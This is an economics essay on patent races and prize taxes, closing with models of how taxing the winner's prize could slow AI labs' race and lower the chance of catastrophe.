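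A firm one step behind can still win if the leader relaxes. Suppose the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. One step costs 5 million, two steps cost 12 million, and a coin toss decides a tie. The leader can guarantee a win by taking two steps, but this wastes 7 million if the follower has given up. As in the all-pay auction, both firms randomize. The table shows the equilibrium for a prize of 100 million.

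| | No tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the leader takes two steps | 76% | 52% |
| Chance that the follower tries to catch up | 14% | 28% |
| Follower's chance of winning | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Expected total spending (millions) | 12 | 12 |

Here the tax makes the follower give up less often. By spending an extra 7 million, the leader protects half the prize if the follower catches up. When the prize is smaller, that spending is worthwhile only if the follower is more likely to challenge. The tax shifts spending from the leader to the follower and leaves the total unchanged. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* remarks that a larger reward increases the follower's expected effort, but its equations imply the opposite at this position.

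When the firms are level, the tax clearly reduces competition. Both take two steps per period if half the prize covers the cost of keeping that pace to the finish. With these costs, they do so from eight steps away without the tax, but only from four steps away with it.

### Why effort peaks when firms are level

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which progress is random and firms can adjust their effort at any time. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

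Vickers had solved an early version, a tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of steps ahead. With a one-step lead, the leader works as hard as when the firms were tied, but the follower works half as hard. With a two-step lead, the leader's effort falls to half its original level and the follower's to an eighth. The leader's chance of taking the next step is therefore two in three with a one-step lead and four in five with a two-step lead.

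Economists call this the discouragement effect. *Racing Under Uncertainty* finds a similar effect in a later version of the model, in which progress is continuous and competitors can be unequal. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) cites American presidential primaries, where an early result in New Hampshire can weaken competition in later states.

### A two-step race with and without a tax

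In this example, two firms must each complete two steps, and the first to finish wins a prize of 100 million. The discount rate is 5%. A firm that spends x million a year completes its next step at rate h = 0.1√x, so a rate of h costs 100h² million a year. Each firm can see its rival's position and adjust its spending.

Let Π be a firm's expected profit at the current position. Write A for what it would expect after taking the next step itself, B for what it would expect if its rival took the next step, and g for the rival's rate. The firm's best choice satisfies

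200h = A − Π

and its expected profit satisfies

0.05Π = 100h² − g(Π − B)

The first equation sets the cost of a slightly higher rate equal to the gain from taking the next step. The second sets the yearly return on being in the race equal to the net benefit of the firm's own research minus the expected loss from the rival's progress.

We solve the race backwards. If both firms need one more step, A is 100, B is zero and g equals h. This is the earlier two-firm race, in which each firm has a rate of 0.348 and expects a profit of 30.4 million. When one firm is a step ahead, both firms can therefore expect 30.4 million if the follower draws level. We then use the results for the position with one firm ahead to solve the start of the race.

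| Position | Rate, no tax | Rate, 50% tax | Yearly spending, no tax | Yearly spending, 50% tax | Expected profit, no tax | Expected profit, 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, two steps left | 0.176 | 0.085 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 18.0 | 6.6 |
| Leader, one step left | 0.234 | 0.132 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 23.5 |
| Follower, two steps left | 0.125 | 0.060 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Each firm, one step left | 0.348 | 0.180 | 12.1 | 3.2 | 30.4 | 14.1 |

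Firms put in the most effort when each needs one more step, because the next success decides the race. A leader has less reason to hurry, because it still has an even chance of winning if its rival takes the next step.

In money terms, the tax also cuts spending most when both firms need one more step, by 8.9 million a year for each firm. In percentage terms, rates fall most at the start of the race and for the follower, by 52%, compared with 44% for the leader. A firm with two steps left has to wait longer for the prize, and the tax slows both steps, so discounting reduces the value of its effort more. Without discounting, as in the version that Vickers solved, effort is proportional to the prize at every position, and the tax would halve every rate.

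The expected wait for the discovery rises from 6.1 to 12.0 years. The first firm to complete a step goes on to win 83% of the time without the tax and 84% with it.

The follower never quits in this example, because the first few dollars of research are very productive. But it might quit if it had to pay 3 million to keep its laboratory open. Without the tax, staying in the race would be worth 5.5 million, so the follower would pay. With the tax, staying would be worth only 2 million, so it would quit. The tax would have the same effect if the cost were any other amount between 2 and 5.5 million.

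When the cost is 3 million, the tax raises the expected wait from 6.0 to 13.6 years. The leader has no rival after the first step, so it finishes slowly. But at the start, each firm spends about 1 million a year under the tax, rather than the 0.7 million in the table, because the first step now determines the winner.

### Choosing both the prize and the finish line

A government could also change how far a firm must progress to win. In *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002) studied a planner who chooses the size of the prize and the stage at which the leading firm gets the exclusive right to continue. The winner must still complete the remaining stages to collect the prize. The planner knows what kinds of firms are competing but cannot tell which firm is which kind.

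A large prize encourages fast research, but in a race it also leads both firms to pay for much of the same work. An early patent ends this duplication, though the winner then has less reason to hurry. The prize itself may have a social cost, since monopoly prices keep some customers from buying and a cash prize requires taxes that distort the economy.

The table shows the best rules for two identical firms and a five-stage project, in one of the cases that Judd and colleagues solved numerically. The planner maximizes the social value of the discovery minus research costs and the social cost of the prize. The last two columns are shares of the discovery's social value.

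| Social cost per dollar of prize | When the patent is granted | Best prize | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before research begins | 100% | 87.7% |
| 10 cents | Before research begins | 34% | 83.0% |
| 25 cents | After the last stage | 10% | 81.3% |
| 1 dollar | After the last stage | 8% | 75.5% |

If prizes have little or no social cost, the planner does best to pick one firm at random instead of holding a race. A large prize gives that firm enough reason to work quickly, and nobody duplicates its research. If prizes are costly, the planner offers a much smaller prize and makes the firms compete to the end. Competition keeps them working, while the small prize limits how much they spend on the same stages.

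The planner can respond in the same way if something else limits the prize. With no social cost per dollar, limiting the winner to 10% of the social value moves the best time to grant the patent from before the first stage to after the last. Net social value falls only from 87.7% to 83.5%. A government that taxed the prize heavily could therefore recover some of the lost speed by granting patents later.

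A race has another benefit when the firms are unequal, because the less efficient one is likely to fall behind. But a rival that is only slightly less efficient makes duplication worse, since it keeps competing at higher cost. In an example where prizes have no social cost, the net value of a race falls as the weaker firm's costs increase to about 1.4 times the stronger firm's, and then rises as the weaker firm cuts back. Choosing a firm at random remains better than a race until the cost ratio reaches about 2.5.

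The simulations also qualify the finding that effort peaks when firms are level. In one race, a firm with twice its rival's costs got lucky and took the first step. Both firms then invested more, and both cut back when the rival drew level.

The published version, *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (2012), concludes that races are undesirable only if prizes have low social costs, the firms are similar and the planner counts everyone's costs and benefits. A planner who cares only about consumers always prefers a race, because the firms bear the duplicated costs.

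### When each winner is soon replaced

In many industries, a winner's profits last only until somebody makes a better product. *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation* (Hunt 2001) models this as an infinite sequence of patent races. The latest winner, the incumbent, earns a yearly profit while the other firms compete to replace it. Hunt assumes for simplicity that the incumbent does not enter the next race, though it would have less reason to do so anyway, since a new discovery would partly replace its own profits.

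Let π be the incumbent's yearly profit before tax, n the number of challengers and h the discovery rate of each. If every discovery earns a patent, the value of the profits from winning is

(1 − t)π / (r + nh)

A lasting tax reduces the numerator of this fraction. It also reduces h, because every future challenger has less to gain. The incumbent earns less each year but keeps its position for longer.

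Suppose the yearly profit is $20 million, there are two challengers, and costs and the discount rate are the same as in the two-step race. The two effects then combine as follows, with money in millions of dollars.

| | No tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit after tax | 20 | 10 |
| Average time as incumbent | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Value of the profits from winning | 46.5 | 31.9 |
| Yearly spending per challenger | 3.6 | 1.7 |

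If the average time as incumbent had stayed at 2.6 years, the tax would have halved the value of winning to 23.2 million. Because incumbents stay in place longer under the tax, the value falls by only 31%, to 31.9 million. Discoveries therefore take 44% longer to arrive, whereas the same tax would nearly double the wait in a single race with yearly payment.

The tax's effect differs more between repeated races and a single race when returns to spending diminish slowly. With very little discounting and a fixed number of challengers, spending in repeated races is proportional to the after-tax profit. If a 1% increase in spending raises the discovery rate by 0.8%, a 50% tax lengthens the wait for a discovery by 74% in repeated races, compared with 1,500% in a single race with yearly payment.

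This protection depends on winners losing their position. Vickers studied two firms that bid for a series of patents, and found that if they compete fiercely on price, the firm with lower costs wins every patent. In that case a tax cannot prolong the firm's lead, because its rival would never have displaced it.

Hunt's model has free entry. Any firm can pay once to set up a laboratory and then compete in every later race. If a tax lowers the yearly profit, fewer firms enter, but each entrant spends as much as before. Suppose a laboratory costs 20 million in the example above. Without a tax, nine challengers enter and each spends 1 million a year. With a 50% tax, four enter and each still spends 1 million a year, so the average wait for a discovery rises from 1.1 to 2.5 years.

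These numbers compare an industry that developed without the tax with one that developed with it. If the government introduced the tax after nine challengers had built their laboratories, none would leave, because they could not recover the building costs and would still expect to profit from future races. Each would spend less instead, and the average wait would rise only to about 1.6 years. The full effect would appear only as laboratories aged and firms did not replace them.

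Hunt's main subject was how large an improvement must be to earn a patent. A stricter standard denies patents to small improvements, but lets each incumbent keep its profits for longer. Up to a point, tightening the standard attracts more firms and speeds up innovation. The standard that produces the fastest innovation is less strict when profits are lower, so it would also be less strict under a prize tax. Challengers already displace incumbents more slowly in a taxed industry, so the extra profits from a stricter standard would come later and be worth less today.

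## When races run too fast, and the tax that would correct them

A patent race runs too fast when firms spend more on speed than an earlier discovery is worth to society. A prize tax can correct this. In the earlier example with three firms that pay at the start, the right rate is about 84% if the discovery is worth no more to society than to the winner. But most inventions also benefit customers and other inventors. If the social value were more than about 14 times the prize, the same race would be too slow even without a tax.

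### What society gains from a faster race

Suppose a laboratory works a little faster, beats its rival by a month, and wins the whole prize of $100 million. Society gets the discovery one month sooner, which is worth only about $400,000 if the discovery's social value is also $100 million and the annual discount rate is 5%.

To find the best pace, imagine a planner who sets the same spending x for each of the n firms and does not care which of them wins. The planner wants to maximize the discounted social value of the discovery minus the cost of all the research:

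W · nh / (nh + r) − nx

The best x satisfies

W · h′(x) · r / (nh + r)² = 1

Without a tax, the firm's own condition from earlier is

V · h′(x) · [(n − 1)h + r] / (nh + r)² = 1

The firm's condition differs from the planner's in having V instead of W and an additional term, (n − 1)h, which is the combined discovery rate of the firm's rivals. This term represents races that the firm wins by spending more and that a rival would otherwise have won. Those wins are worth the whole prize to the firm, but for the planner they only change who wins.

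The firms are therefore racing too fast if

V/W > r / [(n − 1)h + r]

where h is each firm's discovery rate in the untaxed race. The right side is the share of a firm's gain from speeding up that comes from the earlier date. The rest comes from its rivals' lost chances.

In the three-firm example, h is 0.329 and r is 0.05, so the right side is 0.05/0.708, or about 7%. When a firm spends enough to add a dollar to its expected winnings, 93 cents of it come out of the other two firms' expected winnings. If W equals V, the last dollar each firm spends is worth 7 cents to society.

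Loury compared the two conditions for the case where W equals V. The right side is below one with two or more firms, so the firms always race too fast in that case. The table shows how much too fast they race in the example, with money in millions of dollars.

| | Untaxed race | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per firm | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Expected wait | 1.0 years | 2.6 years |
| Discounted social value | 95.2 | 88.6 |
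| Total research spending | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Net social value | 62.7 | 83.6 |

Competition brings the discovery forward by about 19 months. The earlier discovery is worth 6.6 million to society but costs an additional 27.4 million. The comparison holds the number of firms at three, so it leaves out any waste from excess entry.

### The corrective tax

With a prize tax, the firms will choose the planner's pace if the after-tax prize is

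(1 − t)V = W · r / [(n − 1)h + r]

Here h must be the planner's discovery rate, 0.130 in the example, rather than the rate in the untaxed race. With V and W both at 100 million, the formula gives

100 × 0.05 / (0.259 + 0.05) = 16.2

The winner should keep 16.2 million, which means a tax of about 84%.

A lower tax can achieve much of the improvement. The 50% tax in the earlier example raises net social value from 62.7 to 77.2 million, about 70% of the possible gain. The first cuts in spending slow the race the least because spending has diminishing returns.

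If firms pay year by year until one succeeds, the best expected wait is 2.9 years and the corrective tax is 73%. The rate is lower because a tax slows this kind of race more. The untaxed race is also closer to the right pace in one respect, since it becomes too slow once W is only about 11 times V.

The corrective rate also depends on the discount rate, the number of firms and the productivity of research. The next table shows the effect of changing one of these at a time in the race with payment at the start. The tax and the best wait are calculated with W and V both equal to 100 million. The last column shows how large W must be before the untaxed race is too slow.

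| | Corrective tax | Best expected wait | Untaxed race too slow if W exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms, 5% discount rate | 84% | 2.6 years | 14 times V |
| 1% discount rate | 94% | 4.2 years | 68 times V |
| 10% discount rate | 76% | 2.1 years | 7.5 times V |
| Two firms | 77% | 3.0 years | 8.1 times V |
| Six firms | 89% | 2.0 years | 27 times V |
| Research ten times less productive | 45% | 16.4 years | 2.2 times V |

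When the discount rate is low, society loses little by waiting for an invention, so it has little reason to spend more to get it sooner. Additional rivals increase the chance that a firm's success merely pre-empts another firm's.

The result changes most in the last row, where research is ten times less productive and the untaxed race takes 11.5 years on average. A firm that makes the discovery today may have brought it forward by a decade, so its gain is much closer to society's. A tax designed for a race that firms expect to finish within a year or two would be far too high for a discovery that is probably many years away.

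Barzel's remedy of auctioning the right in advance would avoid some of these calculations. In Haddock's farmland example, the surplus from moving west at the right time is worth 1,100 in year t. If the government charged 1,100 for the land, a farmer who moved a year early would get only 990 in return, so nobody would move before year t. Haddock notes that the United States sold much of its interior to private owners. But a government can only sell something it can describe, and nobody can yet describe many of the next decade's most important inventions.

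### Compensating the losers

A government could have the winner pay the losers instead of taxing the prize. In *Property Rights and Efficiency in Mating, Racing, and Related Games* (1982), Dale Mortensen worked out that the payment should compensate every other firm for the chance it lost when the race ended.

If the firms in the three-firm example work at the planner's pace, the prize is worth 88.6 million to them together after discounting for the expected wait, or 29.5 million each. When one of them succeeds, it pays 29.5 million to each of the other two and keeps 41 million. A firm that speeds up therefore compensates its rivals for the chances it takes from them, and gains only from the time saved. Each firm spends 1.7 million, the same as under the 84% tax.

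Under Mortensen's rule, the loser receives exactly what it could have expected from continuing the race. The transfer of about 32% in Doraszelski's two-firm race is an example. The rule produces the same pace as the corrective tax, but each firm expects a profit of 28 million, compared with 3 million under the tax and 21 million in the untaxed race.

The high profit would attract outsiders, and some might set up laboratories mainly to collect compensation for losing. Somebody would also have to estimate each loser's chance of winning, and the losers would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

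Even accurate payments would correct only the harm that firms do to one another. They make competing firms choose the pace that maximizes their joint profit, which is too slow if the discovery also benefits others. If W were ten times V in the example, the best expected wait would be 1.1 years, but Mortensen's rule would still produce one of 2.6 years.

Two opposing effects of this kind can cancel out. *The Matching Process as a Noncooperative Bargaining Game* (Mortensen 1982) analyzes people who search for partners, such as workers and employers. Somebody who searches harder benefits the partner they find, but people ignore this benefit and therefore search too little. In one version of the model, every new match also leaves fewer partners for everyone else, and people ignore this too. If the gains from each match are divided the right way, the two effects offset each other and people search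 as much as they should.

### Crowding and spillovers

A firm's research has two opposing effects. It causes losses for rivals (crowding), and it creates benefits that the winner does not capture (spillovers). Dixit (1988), in *A General Model of R&D Competition and Policy*, showed that comparing the market's choice with the best one means weighing these effects against each other. Dixit's model is more general than Loury's because firms can differ and they pay some of their costs at the start and some as they go. Dixit also considered corrective taxes and subsidies, and policies that help a group of colluding firms.

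In Loury's race, the condition for racing too fast can be rearranged to compare the two effects directly:

(n − 1)h · V > r · (W − V)

The left side is crowding. In the three-firm example, a firm's rivals have a combined discovery rate of 0.658, so crowding is $65.8 million a year. The right side is the yearly interest on the benefits that go to others rather than the winner. If W is $300 million, these benefits are $200 million and the interest is $10 million a year, which is less than crowding, so the firms are racing too fast. The two sides are equal when the benefits to others reach about $1.3 billion.

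### How large the social value could be

Customers' gains alone can make W much larger than V. Suppose a company sells a patented drug at the most profitable price for twenty years, after which competition brings the price down to cost. The demand curve is a straight line that does not change over time, and the discount rate is 5%. If the patent is worth 100 million to the company, customers gain 50 million while it is in force and 116 million after it expires, so W is 266 million.

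This is still far below the 1.4 billion at which the untaxed three-firm race would have the right pace. But a discovery can also lead to further inventions. If it brings a line of later drugs forward by a year, W should include the benefits of getting each one a year earlier. For a basic technology with many uses, the benefits from later inventions could easily be larger than the direct benefits to customers.

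Failed research can also be useful, because a losing laboratory may train scientists, rule out a wrong approach or discover something else. If W equals V in the three-firm example, the last dollar of research brings only 7 cents of benefit through earlier discovery, so these by-products would have to be worth 93 cents per dollar of research to justify the untaxed pace.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, modeled firms that make an intermediate breakthrough and must decide whether to disclose it, which would let other firms learn from it. They found that too large a reward for winning can discourage disclosure and slow innovation. A prize tax might then speed up discovery, if the extra sharing helped more than the reduction in research hurt.

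W can also be smaller than V. A new drug that is barely better than an existing one may earn its maker a large profit by taking the existing drug's customers. Companies also patent substitutes for their own inventions to keep competitors out. Doraszelski mentions these "patent fences" as a reason society might gain less from a patent than its owner does.

The next table shows how the best tax changes with W if the prize stays at 100 million. It also compares net social value under three policies, in millions of dollars.

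| Social value (W) | Best tax | Net value with no tax | Net value with 84% tax | Net value with best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 63 | 84 | 84 |
| 200 | 74% | 158 | 172 | 173 |
| 500 | 51% | 443 | 438 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 21% | 919 | 881 | 920 |
| 2,000 | 26% subsidy | 1,871 | 1,767 | 1,873 |

An 84% tax is better than no tax as long as W is below about 4.2 times V. Above that, society loses more from the delay than it saves through the tax. When W is 1 billion, the best tax leaves society only about 1 million better off than no tax, whereas an 84% tax leaves it 38 million worse off. A government that thinks W might be very large therefore risks much more by taxing heavily than by not taxing.

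### Estimates of social and private returns

Economists have tried to compare society's gains from research with those of the firms that pay for it. Most of these studies report rates of return, the yearly benefit as a percentage of the money invested. An early study by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues (1977) examined 17 industrial innovations and, as Doraszelski reports, found a median return of 56% for society and 25% for the innovating firm.

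Converting a 56% return into a value of W requires further assumptions. If every innovation cost its maker the same amount and produced a constant yearly benefit forever, these medians would imply that W is about 2.2 times V. The three firms in the example would then still be racing too fast, and the best tax would be about 72%.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated two effects of a company's research on other firms. The research can help firms that work on similar technologies, but it can also take sales from firms that sell similar products. These are often different firms. IBM and Intel, for example, might use related technologies without competing for the same customers.

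The three economists measured how close American companies were in technology by comparing the fields in which they held patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries in which they sold. To isolate the effect of research, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. They found that technology spillovers outweighed the losses to competitors. Additional research returned about 55% to society and 21% to the company that paid for it.

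Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the analysis to three decades of data in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019). They estimated that the social return was about four times the private return, and that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

These later estimates are stronger evidence against a tax than Mansfield's medians, although the ratios look similar. They concern additional research, and in Loury's race the social return on the last dollar, divided by the private return, is

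(W/V) · r / [(n − 1)h + r]

The formula already includes the crowding effect. If the ratio is above one, the race is too slow. A ratio of 2.6 (55% divided by 21%) in the three-firm example would imply that W is about 37 times V, and the government would have to nearly double the prize to reach the best pace. If W were instead 2.6 times V, the best policy would be a tax of about 68%.

Studies of the whole economy also suggest there is too little research. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Charles Jones and John Williams used a model of economic growth to interpret earlier estimates of how research affects productivity. They concluded that the best level of research investment was at least two to four times the actual level.

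Their next paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), gave more weight to the case for overinvestment. Its model included duplicated research and the profits that old products lose to new ones, along with consumer gains and knowledge spillovers. With realistic numbers, firms typically still did too little research. They did too much only if duplication was severe and the interest rate was high.

The interest rate has a different effect here than in the earlier table, where a higher discount rate lowers the corrective tax. The difference arises because the table holds W fixed. In a growing economy, much of the social value comes from later inventions, and a higher interest rate makes those benefits worth less today.

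### Policy when the government cannot identify the best researchers

*Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies* (Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva, 2022) asks how a government should tax and subsidize innovative companies if it can't tell which are good at research. The government can see how much a company spends on laboratories and scientists, but not how well the company uses them.

If the government could see everything, it could subsidize research to account for spillovers and reward inventors with prizes. But when it can't see how able companies are, a generous subsidy may mostly enrich companies that would have done well anyway. Highly productive companies might also find it profitable to act like less productive ones to get a subsidy meant for those companies. The government should therefore sometimes subsidize research less than the spillovers alone would justify.

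Akcigit and colleagues fitted their model to data on American companies and patents, using the 2013 estimates of spillovers. They found that the most productive companies gained disproportionately more from additional research spending. In the best simple policy they describe, the tax rate on additional profits falls as profits rise, and the subsidy rate on additional research falls as research spending rises. A constant tax rate on profits, combined with the same kind of subsidy, does almost as well.

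This is nearly the opposite of a heavy tax on the largest prizes. One reason is that each company in the model improves its own product rather than racing others for a single discovery, and its research makes other companies more productive through spillovers. The model is therefore a better guide to taxing companies in general than to taxing the winner of one crowded race.

### From the average to a single race

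An economy-wide estimate of the return on research combines many kinds of research. A large company might compete with five rivals for one drug, study a rare disease that nobody else is working on, and improve its factories. If tax incentives lead it to do more research, the estimated return is an average over everything it adds, and can be high even if almost all the money it spends on the drug race is wasted.

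Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) used an even broader average in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. They compared the benefits of economic growth with the total cost of innovation, which includes spending on failures and duplicated work. Even under conservative assumptions, the benefits were many times the cost.

Firms can race too fast even when the average return on their research is high. In the three-firm example with W equal to V, society gets about $2.90 for every dollar the firms spend, but the last dollar returns only 7 cents. Society would therefore gain if the firms spent less than they do untaxed, but it would lose if they stopped research altogether.

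The averages matter most for a broad tax. If a government taxed every successful inventor, it would discourage researchers working alone on a problem as well as those in crowded races, and the evidence suggests that society would lose more than it gained. To justify a tax on one race, a government would need to know how soon rivals would make the same discovery, how much of its value the winner would capture, and whether faster development creates dangers that ordinary estimates of returns leave out.

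The corrective tax depends heavily on how productive research is. For the drug with a social value of 266 million, the tax is about 68% if three firms expect to find it in about a year. If research is ten times less productive, so that they expect to need more than eleven years, the untaxed race is slightly too slow, and the government should add about 17% to the prize.

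## Races in which speed endangers everyone

If AI developers hold back only because a catastrophe would end their profits, taxing all those profits at the same rate does not slow them down, because it reduces what they could lose along with what they could win. A tax on the winner's prize alone can still slow the race if the losers have something of their own to protect.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 billion. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth $50 billion. If one hurries, its chance of winning rises to 60%, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Hurrying is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100, or $54 billion, so the firm hurries. After a 50% tax, hurrying is worth $27 billion and being careful is worth $25 billion, so it still hurries.

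The tax would change the firm's decision if hurrying also cost $3 billion in extra computing that the firm could not deduct. Hurrying would then gain the firm $1 billion without the tax but lose it $1 billion with the tax.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the temptation to neglect safety in a race. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

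A firm may still benefit if a rival wins safely. Count the prize as 1, and write z for the winner-loser gap, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − z. Suppose that the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to s − 0.2. The leader picks the highest level of safety at which overtaking isn't worthwhile:

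s − 0.2 = (1 − z)s, which gives s = 0.2/z

If z is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If the government taxes the winner's prize at 30% and the losers' benefits stay the same, the same condition becomes 0.7(s − 0.2) = 0.5s. Safety rises to 0.7 and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. But if losing is worth nothing, z equals 1 and the right side is zero, so safety stays at 0.2 at any tax rate.

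### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI developers to donate part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this pledge to the 2016 model.

The clause works like a prize tax whose revenue goes to causes the firms care about. Suppose the winner donates half of its prize, and every firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it. Winning safely is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Losing is worth 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, because losers value the winner's success half as much as before but also value the donations. The runner-up compares 0.8(s − 0.2) with 0.55s, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.64. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%.

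If the firms placed no value on the donations, winning would be worth 0.5 and losing 0.25. Both values would have halved, so safety would stay at 0.4. Donations make the race safer only by narrowing the relative gap between winning and losing.

Firms might sign such a clause voluntarily. Suppose two firms do not yet know their capabilities, which are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. With z at 0.5 and no clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 58% of the prize. If the clause made the winner donate everything, the firms would have no reason to cut safety, and each could count on the full value of the donations. They would therefore sign if they valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five firms, the chance of disaster without the clause would be 45%, and they would sign if they valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents.

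Bova and colleagues also asked whether a firm would regret signing once it knew it was ahead. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 without a clause. If the firms value donations at 60 cents on the dollar, donating 71% of the prize would make full safety possible and raise the leader's payoff to 0.71. This assumes that every competitor signs and the winner pays, but O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with such large profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

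### Three labs and a common danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of n labs spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

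Slower progress gives the labs more time to learn about safety. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the later catastrophe rate by about 64%. But a slower lab also spends longer running dangerous systems at each level of capability, so delay is useful only if the extra research lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. If they avoid one, each lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins the prize V. A lab's expected payoff is

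(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount factor) × (B + V × chance of winning)

A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by e^k. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

To find the equilibrium, consider a lab that could finish one month sooner. It would collect its payoff earlier, which raises the value of that payoff by the monthly discount rate r. It would also have a better chance at the prize, which adds a further k(n − 1)p/n. Here p is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain:

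p = V / (V + nB)

The cost is a higher risk of catastrophe. Adding up the catastrophe rate over the whole period gives the total danger. A total of 1.39, for example, corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Write M for the amount by which total danger would fall if all the labs took one month longer. Each lab causes only 1/n of the danger, so a lab that finishes a month sooner adds M/n. The labs stop speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

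M = nr + k(n − 1)p

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and p equal to one half, the right side is 8.25%. The labs put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, to maximize their combined payoff. No lab can gain on another, and the rule takes into account the full danger to the labs, so the condition is M = r. Research falls to 0.06% of computing, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. This pace is best for the labs as a group, but society might prefer a different one, since the calculation leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

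### Taxing the prize or everything

Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.25% in the racing condition. Gan solved the model again with p reduced from one half to one quarter and k unchanged, though he did not study a tax. Research fell to 8.4% of computing and the chance of catastrophe to 48.7%.

With three labs, p is one half when the prize, V, is three times as large as B, and one quarter when V equals B. The drop from one half to one quarter is therefore equivalent to a two-thirds tax on the prize alone. A tax at the same rate on the labs' whole payoff would reduce V and B in the same proportion, so it would not change p or the race.

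The table shows the effects of several taxes, calculated from Gan's formulas and the cases he solved. It assumes B is $100 billion and V is $300 billion. The treasury keeps the revenue except in the last row. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Winner ends up with | Each loser ends up with | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 400 | 100 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
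| Two-thirds tax on the prize | 200 | 100 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two-thirds tax on everything | 133 | 33 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two-thirds tax on B only | 333 | 33 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One third of the prize goes to the losers | 300 | 150 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

The labs' choices depend only on the ratio between what a winner and a loser end up with. That ratio is four to one without a tax and two to one in both cases where the race slows. Taxing only the labs' ordinary business raises the ratio to ten to one, and the labs then put all the computing they can into capability research.

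Sharing the tax revenue equally among the firms did not change research in a lottery contest, but it does in Gan's model, where a catastrophe would destroy each lab's share. The labs therefore have more to lose and become more careful. If they share the revenue equally, a 50% tax on the prize slows the race as much as a two-thirds tax whose revenue the treasury keeps.

These results depend on how much a losing lab keeps. Gan assumed that the prize makes up half the total value. If the prize were instead nine times as large as B, and k were lower so that the labs still chose 50% research without a tax, a two-thirds tax on the prize would leave research at roughly 15% and the chance of catastrophe at just under 60%. If losing labs kept nothing, no tax rate below 100% would slow the race.

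A tax might have a larger effect if it also drove out one of the labs. With two labs and a prize equal to B, research would fall to just under 4% of computing and the chance of catastrophe to about 35%. This assumes that two labs working at a given pace are as dangerous together as three.

Gan also studied other ways to reduce the danger. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing to safety, the labs would raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If one lab alone adopted the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance would fall to 57%. The two-thirds prize tax does slightly better than either, but still leaves the chance far above the 6% under a common rule.

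### If the danger is smaller

The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also calibrated the model to a 25% chance at full speed. With that calibration, the labs still put half of their computing into capability research, but they stop at an M of only 1.7%. Discounting and each lab's disregard for the danger to its rivals again account for 0.75 percentage points of that, so the prize accounts for slightly less than one point.

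A two-thirds tax on the prize would lower the 1.7% to about 1.2%, a reduction of a little over a quarter, compared with nearly half in the first calibration. Even if the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would use 5.2% of their computing for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 10%, compared with 3.8% under a common rule. A prize tax therefore removes a smaller share of the problem when the danger is lower, because more of the remaining haste has nothing to do with winning.

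Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. He chose k so that three racing labs would use half of their computing for capability research, which makes the 18 months an assumption of the model rather than a prediction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of k produces that share, because the labs would use more than half of their computing for capability research even without a contest.

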